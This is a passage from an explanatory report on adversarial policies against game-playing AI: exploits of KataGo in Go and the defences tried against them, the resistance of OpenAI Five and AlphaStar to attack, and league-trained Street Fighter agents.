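Most of that computation seems to have gone into running KataGo. The attacker played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo had, but the later games took a lot of computation because KataGo searched thousands of positions before each move. Partway through training, when the attacker had used 4.7% as much computation as KataGo's training, it won about 65% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, and at 7.6% it won 94%.

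The effort also went mainly into discovering the exploit. Reusing it takes little effort, as Pelrine and others showed by learning it themselves. Protecting a program by making attacks harder to discover would therefore work only if no attacker ever succeeded, or if the resulting strategy was too complicated to pass on.

The weaknesses do seem to have been hard to find without training an attacker. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. The longer training run would take about three weeks on 100 graphics processors, which is feasible for a company or a university laboratory but not for most hobbyists.

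### Whether KataGo was superhuman

Perhaps KataGo shouldn't be called superhuman if an amateur can beat it after giving it nine extra stones. The answer depends partly on how much KataGo searches. The results at 4,096 visits and above were against a superhuman system, but the passing exploit and the perfect score in the cyclic attacker's first set of games were against KataGo without search, which plays at the level of a weak professional.

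The rest of the objection is about the meaning of "superhuman," which usually describes a program that beats the best humans. KataGo at high visits did so as long as its opponents played ordinary Go. After the cyclic strategy became public, some people who learned it could beat KataGo regularly, so KataGo arguably stopped being superhuman even though the program itself had not changed.

Under a stricter definition, a program would be superhuman only if no human could beat it with any strategy. KataGo failed this test, but nobody could have known that before the attack, because nothing in its record against humans showed this weakness.

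Go programs also had known weaknesses before this attack. Many of them misplay ladders, a beginner's tactic in which a chase can run diagonally across the whole board, even with thousands of search visits. KataGo avoids the problem because Wu wrote a separate routine that detects ladders and passes the result to the network. He also gave the network liberty counts and added some complicated openings to its training. Some of KataGo's reliability thus came from Wu's knowledge of where such programs fail, an approach that works only for weaknesses somebody has already noticed. KataGo's developers later trained it on cyclic positions, but new attacks followed.

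### Chess

No comparable attack on a leading chess program appears to have been published. AlphaZero learned chess by the same method it used to learn Go, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program trained similarly, would be an obvious target. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and recommend attacking strong programs in other games.

Chess programs might well be harder to exploit. The board has 64 squares instead of 361 points, and mistakes often lose material within a few moves, which a search can find. The attacker also has to avoid a draw, which is common between strong chess programs and impossible in Go under the scoring used here. But these are only reasons to expect a difference, and the lack of published attacks could mean that few people have tried.

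## Go: three defences and the attacks that followed

A human who understands the cyclic exploit, in which the attacker captures a ring of KataGo's stones, can easily teach a novice to defend against it. Tseng and colleagues reasoned that a superhuman program should be able to learn the defence too. They tested three defences for a Go program and trained new attackers against each one. Every defended version still lost to at least one new attacker, usually through another form of the same exploit.

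### Three definitions of robustness

Zero exploitability is out of reach in Go, so Tseng and colleagues define three more modest kinds of robustness.

A program is human-robust if it makes no game-losing blunders that a person would avoid. The test uses a hypothetical observer who knows how the game will end and can let a human of ordinary skill choose individual moves in the program's place. The program fails if the human, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a much better result. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits, such as a beginner's needless defensive moves that happen to save a group.

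Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an attacker that wins a chosen share of games against the victim while using no more computation per move than the victim. Experiments can only put an upper limit on it, because somebody may find an attack that takes less computation to train. For a win rate of 50%, it is at most the computation used to train the victim, since an attacker could repeat that training and win half its games against the victim.

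Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the program's results improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how much extra search the program needs to beat a copy of itself. If it needs even more extra search to beat an attacker that loses to amateurs, search is not correcting the mistake efficiently.

### Training on cyclic positions

KataGo's developers had already begun defending against the cyclic attack in December 2022, by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions based on it. When online players found other versions of the ring, the developers added positions based on those too, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent.

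This worked against the original attacker, which eventually stopped winning altogether. But Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned (continued training) that attacker against the May 2023 KataGo network, and the new version won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

By December 2023, KataGo had received more than three times as much of this adversarial training. Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned the attacker again and raised its win rate from 0% to 92%. They don't state how much KataGo searched when the attacker won 92% of games, but it was presumably not very much, because the attacker won only 65% at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

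Another exploit, the "gift" attack, does not involve a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to capture one back, but that capture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. As a result, one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. The gift would not have helped KataGo even if the recapture had been legal. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

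The gift attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which this network is already superhuman, but its win rate fell sharply beyond about 1,000 visits. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer describes the gift as a blind spot only two or three moves deep. More search would plausibly expose such a short sequence, unlike the longer ones in cyclic attacks.

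In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both new attacks to its training. By May, the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which gets KataGo to build a larger, oblong ring. This attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

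| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

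The attackers were trained differently, so their rising win rates at 4,096 visits do not show that KataGo became easier to exploit. The win rates also give no sign that the weakness was disappearing. The shares in the last column include the training each attacker inherited from earlier ones. Fine-tuning the large-ring attacker took only 293 GPU-days, 0.7% of the computation used to train the network it beat, and the attacker was still improving when the researchers stopped.

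The large-ring attacker also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the attacker that had trained against that network. The earlier attacker had therefore missed a better exploit, despite almost four times as much fine-tuning. KataGo's developer suggests that each attacker finds one or two flaws somewhat arbitrarily and then concentrates on them, while many others remain undiscovered. Each update to KataGo's training could therefore remove the flaws an attacker had found and leave the rest.

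### Nine rounds of attack and repair

If each attacker finds only a few flaws, one remedy is to keep training new attackers and fixing the flaws they find. Tseng and colleagues did this for nine rounds, starting from the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker, whose weights were frozen, and the rest against itself to preserve its general strength. The researchers then froze the victim and fine-tuned the attacker against it. This used far more adversarial games than KataGo's official training did, and nobody had to write positions by hand.

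The victim quickly learned to beat each attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games against them. But it rarely reached a 100% win rate, even against opponents that played poor Go.

The ninth attacker then won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against a victim using more than 512 visits. Its training, including everything it inherited, took 26% as much computation as the victim's.

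All nine attackers used a ring. They differed mainly in the ring's size and position and in the shape of their stones inside it. For example, the second attacker built a very large group inside the ring, while the ninth built a small diamond. A human can counter all of these by capturing the stones inside before the attacker captures the ring. The victim seems to have learned particular shapes but not this general rule.

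The ninth attacker had practised against every intermediate version of the victim, which was arguably an unfair advantage because an outsider would normally see only the finished program. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a separate attacker without access to those versions, starting from an early checkpoint that had not yet discovered the cyclic exploit.

The separately trained attacker also learned to capture rings. It leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture, then threatens to cut the victim's ring at a weak joint. The victim could save the ring by capturing some of those stones, but it fills in the joint instead and loses the whole ring on the next move. The attacker was trained with less than 5% as much computation as the victim, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another new attacker, fine-tuned from the original one, won 91% at 512 visits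 and 5% at 4,096.

The attackers used 600 visits per move against a victim with 512. To test whether this extra search explained their wins, Tseng and colleagues reduced the search of these two attackers and the gift attacker. With 64 visits, the attackers still won between 55% and 91% of games, and with no search they won 13% to 29%.

The low win rates at 4,096 visits are the best evidence that repeated repairs helped. The original attacker had quickly learned to beat the unprotected KataGo at high search settings, but neither of the separately trained attackers managed this against the repaired version. More training might still have changed the result, since the original attacker had made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked. The ninth attacker's 42% win rate at 65,536 visits also shows that the repaired program had a serious weakness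 at high search, even if it was harder for an outsider to find.

The repairs made the program slightly weaker at ordinary Go. Its estimated rating at 4,096 visits was 107 Elo points below the unprotected version's, though still more than 1,000 points above the highest human rating.

### Why a known attack is cheap to stop

Over the nine rounds, training the victim took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, or 18 times as much. In the fourth round, training the victim to beat the previous attacker took 8 GPU-days, and training the next attacker against that victim took 1,195.

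The difference makes sense. A frozen attacker uses much the same trick in every game, so the victim's repeated mistake provides a clear training signal about what to change. The next attacker has to find a new trick against a program that has just learned to stop its best strategy. Like the original attacker, it also has to run the victim's search throughout its training games.

A defender who wants to stop attacks that nobody has used yet has to find them first, which means training attackers too, so these figures don't show that defenders have the advantage. The final victim's defence took about 6,600 GPU-days in total, including the original attacker and the first eight rounds, while the separate attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits took 1,401.

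Tseng and colleagues conclude that the offence-defence balance, meaning how much an attacker can achieve for a given effort compared with a defender, favours the attacker in Go. This is right for the ninth attacker and for defenders with limited search. But for an attacker without access to the intermediate versions, the balance depended heavily on how much search the defender used. With 1,401 GPU-days of compute, the attacker won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096.

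The defences also made some attacks harder for people to carry out. Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who had beaten KataGo with the original exploit, needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce the first cyclic attack on the December 2023 network at 512 visits. He could reproduce the gift attack at a single visit but failed at 256 and 512. He found the large ring attack much easier and beat the same network with it on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

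None of the protected programs was robust by the researchers' own definitions. All of them failed the human test because an amateur could almost always have avoided the losing blunders. The strongest attackers were also harder to overcome with extra search than a copy of the program itself. Extra search helped much more against the gift attacker and the separate attacker that left its stones open to capture.

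An online discussion, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, had offered two possibilities. Either KataGo handled rings almost correctly and had one or two bugs that training could fix, or it had a huge number of errors and someone could always train a new attacker. The nine rounds look more like the second. However, nearly all the reliable attacks are versions of the ring, so a program that learned to evaluate rings in general would be safe from most of them.

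Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually achieve this, and that the main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find attacks. They suggest developing attack methods that need less computation, or using training methods such as policy-space response oracles, which might find the exploits automatically. A developer could also keep updating a deployed program as opponents learn to beat it, so that attackers no longer face a frozen victim.

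### Replacing the convolutional network

The defences so far changed the games that KataGo learned from, but the vulnerability might instead come from the type of neural network. The programs that had lost to cyclic attacks all appear to use convolutional networks, which process the board largely by combining information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, can relate distant parts of the board directly.

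To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program from scratch on only its own games, so it could not have copied the mistake from a convolutional program. They estimated its rating with 65,536 visits at 3,974, compared with 3,877 for the highest human rating on record, so it was only slightly superhuman. A version with a somewhat lower estimated rating won two of three games against professionals.

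The original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program at that setting and found this attack the easiest of the new ones to carry out.

Including its earlier training, this attacker used 4.7 times as much computation as the transformer it beat. The transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, and fine-tuning the attacker took 409. The experiment shows that a transformer can have the same weakness, but not how much computation an attack would need against one with as much training as KataGo.

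The transformer's depth of 16 layers may not explain its weakness, because the attack still worked on 13×13 boards, where a ring should be easier to follow all the way round. On an 11×11 board, the researchers set up a ring in a position that was winning for Black, and the program gave White an 80% chance of winning at 512 visits. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2%. With 2,048 visits, the program evaluated the original position correctly too. Tseng and colleagues still don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

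They also trained a convolutional program in the same way for comparison. During training, both programs became stronger at Go and more vulnerable to the original attacker. The convolutional one became vulnerable at a lower level of strength, so the transformer may be slightly more robust.

*ResTNet* (2024) combines the two designs by alternating convolutional and transformer layers, and reports that this significantly reduces how often the cyclic attack succeeds. According to Tseng and colleagues, the hybrid was still vulnerable and was tested on a set of positions from the original attack. The result is encouraging, but KataGo's official training had also stopped the original attack, and the trained network then lost to a fine-tuned version of that attack.

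With convolution ruled out as the sole cause, the remaining explanations from Tseng and colleagues are self-play and deep learning in general. Self-play clearly contributes, because it rarely produces rings. But the repaired programs trained on many rings and still misjudged slightly different ones, which points to a problem with how neural networks generalise. These explanations are hard to separate, because the extra training games contained many rings but relatively few kinds. If a program trained on a much wider variety still lost to new kinds, that would be stronger evidence that deep learning itself is part of the problem.

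None of the attackers could win with a ring or a gift on boards smaller than 11×11. KataGo's lead developer considers 8×8 Go tentatively solved, though not rigorously, so KataGo may play close to perfectly on that size of board and leave little to exploit.

### KataGo's networks of 2025 and 2026

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They left out a larger series that KataGo introduced the same month, because their attack software did not support it.

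KataGo has changed since then. Its training site announced strong new networks in March and April 2026, and by September its training was using new transformer models. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, says that the strongest of the transformers misreads complicated fights less often. The company is describing its own service, and it doesn't say whether the network can handle rings.

Nobody seems to have published an independent adversarial test of the 2025 and 2026 networks. The earlier transformer experiment gives little reason to think that the new architecture will remove the weakness by itself, though KataGo's transformers have been trained much more extensively. KataGo's rising ratings don't show whether the weakness remains, because they come only from games between KataGo networks, which are unlikely to set up the positions that an attacker would.

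## OpenAI Five and AlphaStar: what their resistance to attack shows

The strongest evidence that a game-playing system can withstand clever opponents comes from two video games. OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained alongside agents that looked for its weaknesses, and it was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

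Both games seem to offer an attacker more options than Go does, because players see only part of the map, act many times a minute and can win by surprise. If these programs had obvious weaknesses, one might expect a professional, or one of several thousand strangers, to have found them. Both developers also took precautions against cycling, such as training the program against its older versions. How much this record proves depends on how hard people tried to exploit the programs and what access they had.

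### How OpenAI Five trained

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying the main structure in the other team's base. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program made of five copies of one neural network, one for each hero. It makes about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game. If we count each team as a single player, Dota 2 is a two-player zero-sum game, so the minimax guarantee would cover a team that played an exact equilibrium strategy.

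OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The older versions were included so that it would not forget how to handle strategies its latest version no longer used. Each old version had a score that determined how often training selected it. The score fell when the current program beat that version and stayed the same when the old version won, so training selected the old versions that could still win more often than those that usually lost.

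This resembles fictitious play, but OpenAI used the latest policy instead of the average of all past policies, so the proof that fictitious play converges does not apply. Training also ran into local optima. At one stage, the five heroes learned to move together along a single path and fight anyone they met, which earned quick rewards but gave up the resources on the rest of the map. The researchers then assigned heroes to different paths at random and penalised them for leaving, although a later experiment suggested that this had made little difference. They also varied the heroes, items and starting conditions between games so that the program would train on a wider range of situations.

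During training, OpenAI Five earned rewards for things like collecting resources as well as for winning, and the researchers subtracted the other team's rewards to keep the game zero-sum. An equilibrium of this modified game could still be exploitable in real Dota 2.

A debugging accident showed that the difference mattered. A researcher found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero produced a version that won about 55% of games against the original. Berner and colleagues think training had missed this improvement because it barely affected the modified reward. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a 55% win rate is an average gain of 0.1 per game, so at that point a trivial edit to the program was enough to exploit it by 0.1.

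The program also played a restricted game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts determined which items it bought and controlled the courier that delivered them. OpenAI Five's record is evidence about this smaller game. The other 100 heroes could have given an attacker options that the program had never faced, like the well when it is added to rock-paper-scissors.

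### From losing to professionals to beating the champions

OpenAI Five lost five games against strong human teams in August 2018 and then won all twelve of its listed matches against professional teams between October and April.

| Date | Opponent | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2 | 1 |
| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
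| August 22–23, 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | 0 | 2 |
| October 5, 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
| January 16, 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| February 1, 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| April 13, 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 | 0 |

The loss on August 5 is weak evidence of a flaw in the program's play. According to OpenAI (2018), the audience deliberately chose a bad combination of heroes for the program in that game. Before play began, the program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%, compared with 95% and 76.2% in the two games where it had chosen its own heroes. An ordinary opponent cannot choose the program's heroes, so this was like starting a Go program from a position it would have avoided.

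The two losses later that month came at The International, the game's main tournament. A third party supplied the hero line-ups, and OpenAI had just removed a major restriction. Until then, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, which brought a steady supply of healing items and encouraged the program to attack continuously. At the tournament, the whole team shared one courier that opponents could kill, and the program had trained under this rule for only six days. But OpenAI says in *The International 2018* (2018) that it does not think the courier change caused the losses, and blames insufficient training, bugs and the remaining scripts.

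The lengths of the games suggest a more specific weakness. All five losses lasted over 35 minutes, while none of the program's seven listed wins that summer lasted more than 32. Berner and colleagues describe its early style as risky, because it won quickly if it got ahead but could not recover if it fell behind. A human team that survived the opening therefore had a good chance of winning. In October, the program won two games that lasted more than 48 minutes, so further training seems to have reduced this weakness.

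This is evidence in favour of self-play, which repaired a flaw that strong humans had been able to use. But OpenAI modified the game or the network about every two weeks, and no professional team on the list played more than four games. None of these teams had the chance to find a weakness in one version and then play that version again with a strategy built around it.

OG did try to exploit the program. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that the team opened the match with an unusual line-up aimed at two perceived weaknesses, early ambushes and unpredictable play. OG lost that game in 38 minutes and the next in 21. This failed attempt by the best players in the world is some evidence that the program resists attack, but two games gave them little time to refine their plan.

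The program's speed may also have protected it against people. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average and took in all the visible information at once, whereas a human has to move around the map to see it. People typically take about 250 milliseconds to react to a visual signal in the laboratory and are probably slower during a game. A team might have had the right plan and still lost the fights needed to carry it out. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning would not have this handicap.

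### Four days against the public

OpenAI held the public Arena from April 18 to 21, 2019, partly to see whether creative or unusual play could consistently exploit OpenAI Five. The program played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. It won 7,215 and lost 42, to 29 different teams.

The wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, sometimes immediately after the heroes were chosen. Without them, the program won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. This correction is probably too severe, since many teams presumably left because they were losing. By either figure, the program was extremely hard for the public to beat.

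However, the win rate is an average over all opponents, and each team played only 2.3 games on average. If one team had found a strategy that always worked and used it to win ten games in a row, those games would have made up only 0.14% of the total. The program could still have finished with a 99.4% win rate while being unable to beat that team. The published totals are consistent with such a case. If 28 of the 29 teams that beat the program did so only once, the remaining team won 14 times.

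Berner and colleagues do not give results for individual teams, but the totals show that the losses were concentrated. Only 29 teams shared the 42 wins against OpenAI Five, so 13 of those wins came from teams that had already beaten it. If the wins had been spread at random over 3,193 teams that played equally often, we would expect about 0.3 repeat wins. Some teams must have been much better at beating OpenAI Five than others, or have played far more games.

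That could mean that a few teams had found a weakness, or just that a few were very strong or persistent. A short record isn't enough to tell which. A team with a reliable exploit would win both its games, but a team with a 22% chance of winning each game would also win both about one time in twenty. To measure the worst case, OpenAI would have needed to invite the successful teams back, keep the program frozen and let them play many more games.

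### The second program that beat OpenAI Five

The best evidence of how far OpenAI Five was from an equilibrium is its record against Rerun, a second program that OpenAI trained after the Arena. OpenAI wanted to find out how much it had gained or lost by repeatedly modifying OpenAI Five during training, so it trained Rerun from scratch on the final version of the game, using about a fifth as much computation. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five.

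Rerun's 98% win rate against OpenAI Five means an average gain of 0.96 per game, where the maximum is 1. OpenAI Five was therefore close to maximally exploitable in the strict sense. Its wins against the world champions, OG, had not revealed this because no human team was nearly as strong as Rerun.

Rerun, though, learned by playing itself, so it was not an adversarial policy. It presumably won by being better at Dota 2 in general, while the Go attacker loses to beginners. Rerun's success therefore does not show that OpenAI Five had a weakness that an otherwise poor player could exploit.

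Rerun does give an upper limit on the computation an attack would have needed. It reached a 98% win rate against OpenAI Five with about 20% of the computation used to train OpenAI Five, while the cyclic attack on KataGo used 14% of KataGo's training computation. The comparison is rough, because Rerun benefited from settings that the researchers had discovered during the first run. But Rerun also never practised against OpenAI Five, and an attacker that did might have needed less computation.

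### The AlphaStar league

StarCraft II usually pits two players against each other, so it fits the minimax theorem more simply than Dota 2 does. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. Much of the map is hidden, so players have to scout. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues at DeepMind) describes a game full of strategies that beat one another in cycles, which ordinary self-play can cycle through indefinitely.

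AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by human players in the top 22%. This helped with strategies that a learner would rarely discover by trial and error. For example, an agent that fights well with ground units loses more often when it starts building aircraft, because it doesn't know how to use them, so it goes back to ground units and never learns. Human examples gave AlphaStar a starting point for both. Later training rewarded agents for following strategies sampled from human games and penalised them for straying too far from human-like play.

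After this, AlphaStar trained in a league with three types of agent.

| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | What the agent is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Itself, other main agents and past players of every type | Becoming the finished program |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Main agents, current or past | Finding weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players in the league | Finding strategies that nobody in the league can beat |

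The league regularly stored frozen copies of its agents as new players. It stored a main exploiter once the exploiter was beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or when it reached its time limit. The exploiter then restarted from the version that imitated humans and looked for another weakness. League exploiters worked in a similar way but had only a 25% chance of starting over, and main agents never started over. After 44 days, the league had created almost 900 players.

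Main agents spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on past players. The other 15% went to past main exploiters and to old main agents that they could no longer beat, or to more self-play if there were none. When choosing among past players, the league favoured the difficult ones. An opponent's chance of selection was proportional to

(1 − w)^k

where w is the agent's win rate against that opponent and k is a number that the developers choose. With k = 2, suppose an agent beats three old opponents in 100%, 90% and 50% of games. Their weights are 0, 0.01 and 0.25, so the agent plays the third opponent 96% of the time and never plays the first.

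Fictitious play would have given each opponent a third of the games. In a league of 900 players, a main agent would have faced a newly discovered exploit only once in 900 games, and could have ignored it with almost no drop in its average result. Vinyals and colleagues describe their weighting as an approximation to maximising the agent's worst result instead of its average. This is the right aim for making a program hard to exploit, but that worst result covers only opponents already in the league.

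### How well the exploiters searched

Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the exploiters contributed in a simplified version of the league, with one map and only Protoss players. Main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Under the paper's rating model, the 284-point total gain corresponds to winning about three-quarters of games.

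The exploiters therefore made the main agents stronger, but a rating is an average over a set of test opponents. This set included 20 league exploiters and 20 main agents from early in a full league, so the ratings may have favoured agents that had trained against similar opponents.

Other results from the full training run are more encouraging. As training continued, the main exploiters became less successful, and the main agents improved against 17 test strategies they had not trained against. The researchers also counted cycles of three Protoss players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found around 3 million cycles with at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. The league had evidently produced many narrow strategies, while the main agents had kept improving with little cycling.

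Vinyals and colleagues take the main exploiters' declining success as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. It could also mean that the remaining weaknesses took longer to find than the exploiters had. Each main exploiter restarted from the same imitation of human play and had limited time to beat opponents that kept getting stronger. A search with regular restarts might have missed a strategy that took a long time to emerge, as the original attack on KataGo did.

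The exploiters may also have searched the wrong strategies. As the paper describes it, the penalty for straying from human-like play applied to the league's agents generally. This made sense for a program that had to play against people, but lying on the floor to beat a runner and building odd rings in Go work because normal opponents don't do them. Exploiters that stay close to human play would be less likely to find an equivalent attack in StarCraft II.

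### AlphaStar's games against people

DeepMind first showed AlphaStar to the public in January 2019, after running a shorter version of the league for 14 days. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that the company computed a Nash equilibrium among the league's players, which gave the mixture that was hardest for the others to exploit. For each game in its test matches, it drew a different agent from this mixture instead of choosing a single best agent. These agents beat the professionals Dario Wünsch ("TLO") and Grzegorz Komincz ("MaNa") 5–0 each. All the games were on one map with one race, which was not TLO's usual race.

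This was a sensible use of the theory, but it made it hard for the professionals to learn from their losses. A player who spotted a mistake in one game faced a different agent in the next, which might not make the same mistake. The ten wins therefore did not test whether a person could learn to beat one particular agent.

MaNa then won an exhibition game against a new version, which had trained for only seven days. It had to move a camera like a human player, while the earlier agents could see all visible parts of the map at once. DeepMind internally rated agents of this type almost as highly as the earlier ones and well above both professionals. After its own win over OG, OpenAI (2019) noted that both OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had previously beaten professionals in private but lost to them in live matches.

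The loss shows that an internal rating guarantees little against an opponent from outside the league. It is hard to conclude more from a single game against an unfinished agent. DeepMind does not describe how MaNa won, so it is unclear from its account whether he had found a weakness he could have exploited again. He had already played five games against AlphaStar, though, so this was the closest a professional came to a rematch in those matches.

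The final version of AlphaStar, with a camera and limits on how fast it could act, played 30 games with each race from anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official online service. Its ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, which put it above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

These games tested AlphaStar's strength against opponents who didn't know they were playing it. DeepMind had stopped an earlier round of testing because AlphaStar's anonymity had broken down. This was reasonable because players who recognised the program might have played differently and distorted the rating. But an attacker's main advantage is knowing the victim and playing it many times. Vinyals and colleagues say that the ladder games do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play.

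The final AlphaStar was also not clearly superhuman. To check their rating method, the researchers applied it to 200 recent games by TLO, who had joined the project, and got 6,334, which is higher than AlphaStar's rating with any of the three races. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of 90,000 players, so roughly 180 people could have been at or above its level. If someone had found an exploit, critics could have objected that the victim was too weak, as they could with the attacks on simulated robots.

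### Attacking league-trained agents in Street Fighter

In a smaller experiment, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) froze league-trained agents and trained new attackers against them, which the AlphaStar tests had not done. *FightLadder* presents their test platform, built from old fighting games, and compares several training methods in Street Fighter II. Both players controlled the same character, Ryu, and the agents learned from the images on the screen. The league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side of the screen.

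The researchers froze the highest-rated agents from each method and trained an opponent against each one with the policy-gradient algorithm PPO until the opponent stopped improving. The table gives separate results for agents that played on the left and on the right.

| Training method | Best Elo rating (left / right) | Attacker's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Against the game's built-in opponent only | not reported | 99% / 99% |
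| Two agents learning against each other | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

League training produced far stronger agents than letting two agents learn against each other. On the left side, the 600-point difference implies that the league agent would beat the weaker one in about 97% of games. Yet the attacker won 94% of games against the league agent and 96% against the weaker one, a difference within the margin of error. On the right side, the league agent did slightly worse against its attacker than the weaker agent did. Almost none of the extra strength carried over to games against an opponent trained specifically to beat the agent.

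The league's own exploiters found weaknesses during training. At one stage, a main exploiter could beat every earlier version of the main agent it was targeting, while the current main agent beat nearly every opponent in the league. A developer who looked only at the league's results might have thought that the current agent had few weaknesses left. An outside attacker has an easier job than a main exploiter, because its target doesn't change and it can keep training until it stops improving.

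Human players also beat the agents rather consistently by holding a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment, though the agents defended sensibly when a human attacked.

These agents were much weaker than AlphaStar. The game's built-in opponents were rated 1,395 and 1,541, so the best league agent was ahead of them on the left and slightly behind on the right. It also trained with far less computation than AlphaStar and without human games, which had been essential to AlphaStar's training. Li and colleagues present the result as a problem for training without human knowledge or demonstrations. Their experiment shows that exploiters in the league are not enough to make an agent robust, but it doesn't show whether AlphaStar's much larger league succeeded. Ding's Princeton thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), includes the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

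### What the lack of a known exploit can show

If nobody is known to have exploited a program, how much we should trust it depends on how likely people were to find an exploit if there was one. Suppose we start out 80% confident that a program has a serious weakness, and testers then fail to find one. If they had a 90% chance of finding an existing weakness, our confidence that there is one should fall to 29%. If they had only a 10% chance, we should still be 78% confident.

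OpenAI Five was tested fairly thoroughly for weaknesses that a strong human would notice within a few games. Thousands of teams played it, and a champion team came with a plan. The final program is therefore unlikely to have had a flaw as obvious as its poor play from behind in August 2018. AlphaStar's 90 anonymous ladder games are weaker evidence that it lacked such flaws, because its opponents had no reason to look for flaws specific to the program.

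People would have been much less likely to find a weakness like KataGo's in OpenAI Five. KataGo had been in public use for years before a trained attacker discovered the cyclic exploit, whereas OpenAI Five was open to the public for four days. OpenAI turned it off on April 22, the day after the Arena closed, and Player.One reported that the company planned no more public demonstrations.

To repeat the KataGo attack on AlphaStar or OpenAI Five, an outside researcher would need a frozen copy of the program, or at least a service that let them play against it on request. Vinyals and colleagues released AlphaStar's game recordings, pseudocode and details of its network design, but their list of released material does not include the trained weights. OpenAI published recordings of OpenAI Five's games. An attacker can learn a program's habits from recordings, but cannot find out how it would react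 to a strategy that nobody has tried.

Cost would have been another obstacle, because training an attacker means running both the victim and the game many times. Each agent in the AlphaStar league played 16,000 matches at once, and even Rerun, the smaller of OpenAI's two training runs, used 1,024 graphics processors, plus 51,200 processor cores to simulate its games. An attack might need only a fraction of this computing power, but few academic groups could have afforded even that.

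OpenAI and DeepMind could have frozen their finished agents and trained an attacker against them for as long as it kept improving, with no penalty for unusual play. They had the weights, computing power and working training systems to do so, but neither Berner and colleagues nor Vinyals and colleagues report such a test. DeepMind came closer, because its main exploiters were effectively adversarial policies. "Resisted known attacks" can therefore mean only that OpenAI Five beat almost every human team that played it, and that AlphaStar's main agents got better at beating exploiters that searched for a limited time and stayed close to human play.

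## Poker and Stratego: systems built to approximate an equilibrium

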